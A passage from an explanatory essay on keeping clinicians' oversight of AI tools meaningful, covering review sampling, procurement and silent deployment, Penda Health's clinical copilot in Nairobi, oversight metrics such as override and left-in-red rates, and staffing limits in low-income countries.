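The plan saves 14 hours a day and more than doubles the review time for each of the riskiest outputs, but 570 outputs a day go out unread. Most of them will be harmless, but the software that sorts them will sometimes be wrong. If it puts six urgent messages a day among the 600 routine ones, a 5% sample will pick up about one every three days. A message from Anne that begins with a question about Thursday's appointment and ends with her mother's dizziness could easily go unread.

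A document's risk also depends on how it is used later. Devanand and colleagues put discharge summaries in the lowest tier partly because errors in them are easy to find and reverse. Mrs Doyle's visit note seemed just as safe until the decision tool took her dose from it. A clinic could check the medicines in every note as carefully as it checks treatment advice, and read the rest more quickly.

A service can select outputs for review based on warning signs rather than reviewing a fixed share. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends reviewing cases where the model cites a source that doesn't support its claim or gives different answers when run again, and cases involving a rare or severe illness. This should find more errors per hour than random sampling, though it can't entirely replace random checks.

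### From purchase to retirement

The framework by van de Sande and colleagues includes the four conditions for meaningful oversight (knowledge, time, authority and the ability to intervene) at every stage of a system's life. Duke Health lists these stages as procurement, deployment, monitoring and decommissioning. The clinic could apply the framework to the decision tool at each stage.

Before buying the tool, the clinic should ask the vendor for results in different groups of patients, a monitoring plan and a documented way to disable the tool. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, includes all three in its list of demands. The clinic should also count review time as part of the price. Reviewing 100 recommendations a day at five minutes each takes more than eight hours of clinicians' time, so a cheaper tool with more false alarms could cost more overall. The contract should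 let the clinic pause the tool without a penalty.

The clinic can then run the tool without showing anyone its advice, and compare that advice with what physicians did and how patients fared. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* calls this "silent deployment". It lets the clinic learn the tool's weaknesses in its own setting before patients depend on it. Disagreement with a physician doesn't prove the tool wrong, so somebody still has to judge a sample of the cases.

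Penda Health's experience in Nairobi shows why testing has to cover how clinicians use the model during their working day as well as the model itself. Korom and colleagues report that an early design ran the model only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinical officers had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda moved the check to the moment an officer finishes a section of the record. After launch, staff who watched officers at work found that the software had become too slow to be useful, and engineers cut the average delay to under three seconds. In both cases, officers had the authority to change their decisions, but the advice arrived too late for them to use it comfortably.

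Once the tool is live, the clinic should record which version produced each output and retest it after any important update, as *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends. In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, Liu and Liu (2026) propose five levels of autonomy, from giving information to managing care adaptively, and would lower or suspend a system's powers when the conditions that made them safe no longer hold. For example, if the duty nurse is ill and has no deputy, the chatbot could stop giving patients advice that day and only pass on their answers.

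The clinic also needs a plan for retiring an AI tool. If it drops the chatbot, nobody will ask Mrs Doyle about her weight each morning unless a nurse takes over the calls, and she needs to know that the chatbot's calls have stopped. The clinic should keep the logs, because an error in an old note may go unnoticed until another physician relies on it.

### Whether services keep watching

Little published evidence shows that health services maintain clinician oversight of AI after launch. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for ongoing clinician oversight after deployment. The reviewers proposed a six-point checklist that runs from design to maintenance.

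Yesil's headline overstates the finding. Papers about new AI systems usually concentrate on building and testing them, so a hospital might monitor its tool without the paper mentioning it. Twelve studies is also a very small sample. Even if it were random and the studies reported everything, the review could have found no formal oversight when up to about a fifth of deployments had it. Penda shows that some services monitor their tools. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes continuous monitoring of a system built into the health record, but it also describes working examples as rare.

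Stopping monitoring at launch is risky because a tool can perform worse over time even if no one changes it. For example, if a clinic starts caring for nursing home residents, its decision tool will be used for patients who are frailer and take more medicines than those in its original tests.

### What to measure

Override rates are the easiest measure to collect because software can log them automatically. But a low rate may mean that the tool is good, that reviewers have stopped checking, or that they are overriding the wrong outputs. These three invented clinics each have 1,000 outputs and an override rate of 2%.

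| Clinic | Wrong outputs from the tool | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

A second clinician could tell the clinics apart by reviewing 50 accepted outputs from each. If she recognises every error, she should find none at clinic A, about four at B and one at C. She should also review the overrides, since every override at clinic C made things worse.

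Errors found after sign-off are a more direct measure of what reviewers miss, but the count depends on how hard people look. If the clinic invites families to report mistakes and the count doubles, the notes may be no worse. The safety lead's monthly audit gives a steadier figure because she puts in the same effort each time. Services often measure other things instead. *End-to-End Evaluation* cites a plan for monitoring a scribe across 8,527 visits that tracked documentation time and burnout but not the accuracy of the notes.

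Time per review helps to interpret the other figures. A physician who approves a 25-statement note in ten seconds can't have checked it properly, but a note may stay open for ten minutes only because the physician was interrupted.

Services also need results by patient group. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system can stay accurate overall while getting worse at one hospital or for one group. Suppose the chatbot mishandles 6% of conversations with people who speak little English and 1.8% of the rest. If the first group accounts for 50 of 1,000 conversations a month, the overall error rate is still only 2%. Those 50 conversations would contain about three errors, compared with one at the overall rate. A difference that small could be chance, so the clinic would have to combine several months of results or share data with other clinics.

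*Complementary Vulnerabilities* adds the "double-fault" rate, the share of cases that the clinician and the model both get wrong. Suppose each is wrong in 10% of cases. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases, so the clinician could catch nine of every ten model errors. If the double-fault rate rises to 5%, the clinician could catch half, although neither has become less accurate. To measure this rate, clinicians must sometimes record their own view before seeing the model's output.

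These figures help only if someone acts on them. If a safety lead reports the same dosing error for six months and the tool doesn't change, the reports have only documented the error. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 coaching conversations, suggests looking for changes that followed from clinicians' reviews, such as new alert thresholds or different responses from the AI.

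### Is review often symbolic?

Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues, whose *Lancet* article called human-in-the-loop review "symbolic reassurance", would probably expect many of these jobs to become formalities. In the summary that HIFA carries, they give three reasons: clinicians lack room to question outputs, AI can amplify existing inequities on an enormous scale, and oversight that relies on a single, supposedly neutral reviewer misses harm to people who face several disadvantages at once, such as an older migrant who is also disabled.

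That last argument holds even if reviewers have plenty of time. A nurse who reviews conversations one at a time can't see that the chatbot gives one group worse advice, because the pattern appears only when somebody compares many cases. This is a good reason to track results by group, but individual review is still worth keeping because it can catch a wrong dose.

The evidence on hurried approval is mixed. Physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation missed most of the errors in drafted messages, which fits the criticism that oversight is only symbolic. But the Kenyan officers often rejected the model's advice, so they weren't simply approving it.

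Abulibdeh and colleagues want to treat AI output as one contribution to a clinical discussion, give communities the power to suspend harmful systems, and move liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. In Mrs Doyle's clinic, a patients' panel could review the group results every three months and suspend a tool if necessary. The duty nurse would still need her switch to turn the tool off, because a quarterly review would be too slow for a fault that appears on a Friday night.

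### Where clinicians are scarce

Staffing oversight is much harder in poorer countries. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, according to Agweyu and colleagues. Abulibdeh and colleagues write that oversight that depends on constant human availability is "structurally unrealistic" in many such places and may add risk. For instance, requiring approval could delay treatment while a patient waits for a reviewer who has 60 other people to see.

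In *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, interviewees who work on AI for these countries called human review essential, partly because developers often train models on data from richer countries. The places where a model is most likely to misjudge local conditions may also have the fewest people to correct it.

Penda's clinics offer one way to deal with the shortage. Their tool makes more than 8,000 model calls a day across about 1,000 visits, or roughly eight per visit. Reviewing each call for two minutes would take 16 minutes per visit, longer than the 11-minute median consultation in the later trial. Penda avoids this by having the model check the work of the officer already treating the patient and interrupt her only for a red alert.

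At first, officers often ignored those alerts. Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's last signal in any category was still red. Like a low override rate, a high left-in-red rate is ambiguous, because the officer may not have seen the alert, not have read it, or have had a good reason to disagree.

Penda then worked to change officers' habits. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool's strengths and limits and coached others. Training sessions used real cases in which an alert had improved care. Officers who wrote up visits after the patient had left to collect medicines learned to do it during the visit, while they could still act on an alert. Penda also showed each officer how her rate compared with her colleagues'. Other services may need similar efforts, since a scoping review by Lee and colleagues (2026) reports that widespread and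 sustained use of AI decision tools is uncommon.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports that the left-in-red rate fell from 35–40% to 20% among officers with the tool. It stayed near 40% among officers without it, whose alerts the software recorded but didn't show, so a change in the patients is unlikely to explain the fall. But coaching may not explain all of it either, because the officers were gaining experience and Penda had recently made the software faster. OpenAI funded the study and supplied the model.

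Ranking officers by this measure could also encourage automation bias, because an officer who rejects a bad alert scores worse than one who accepts it. The later trial found that bad alerts are uncommon but do occur. Penda could reduce the problem by having a senior clinician review a sample of rejected alerts and counting only the unjustified rejections.

The later trial added no incentives or enforcement, and officers fully followed only about a fifth of the alerts that experts reviewed. The two studies measured different things, so comparing them doesn't prove that encouragement made the difference.

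Penda's approach partly addresses the concern raised by Abulibdeh and colleagues, because it needs no extra clinician to approve each output. But it needs an electronic record, a quality team and somebody to study the alerts, which a clinic with one officer is unlikely to have. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) notes that smaller organisations may have to set up their own governance. Several small clinics could share a safety lead and combine their error reports, which would also make problems in one patient group easier to spot. A clinic that can't do even that should probably choose a tool that advises an officer during the visit over one that contacts patients without supervision.
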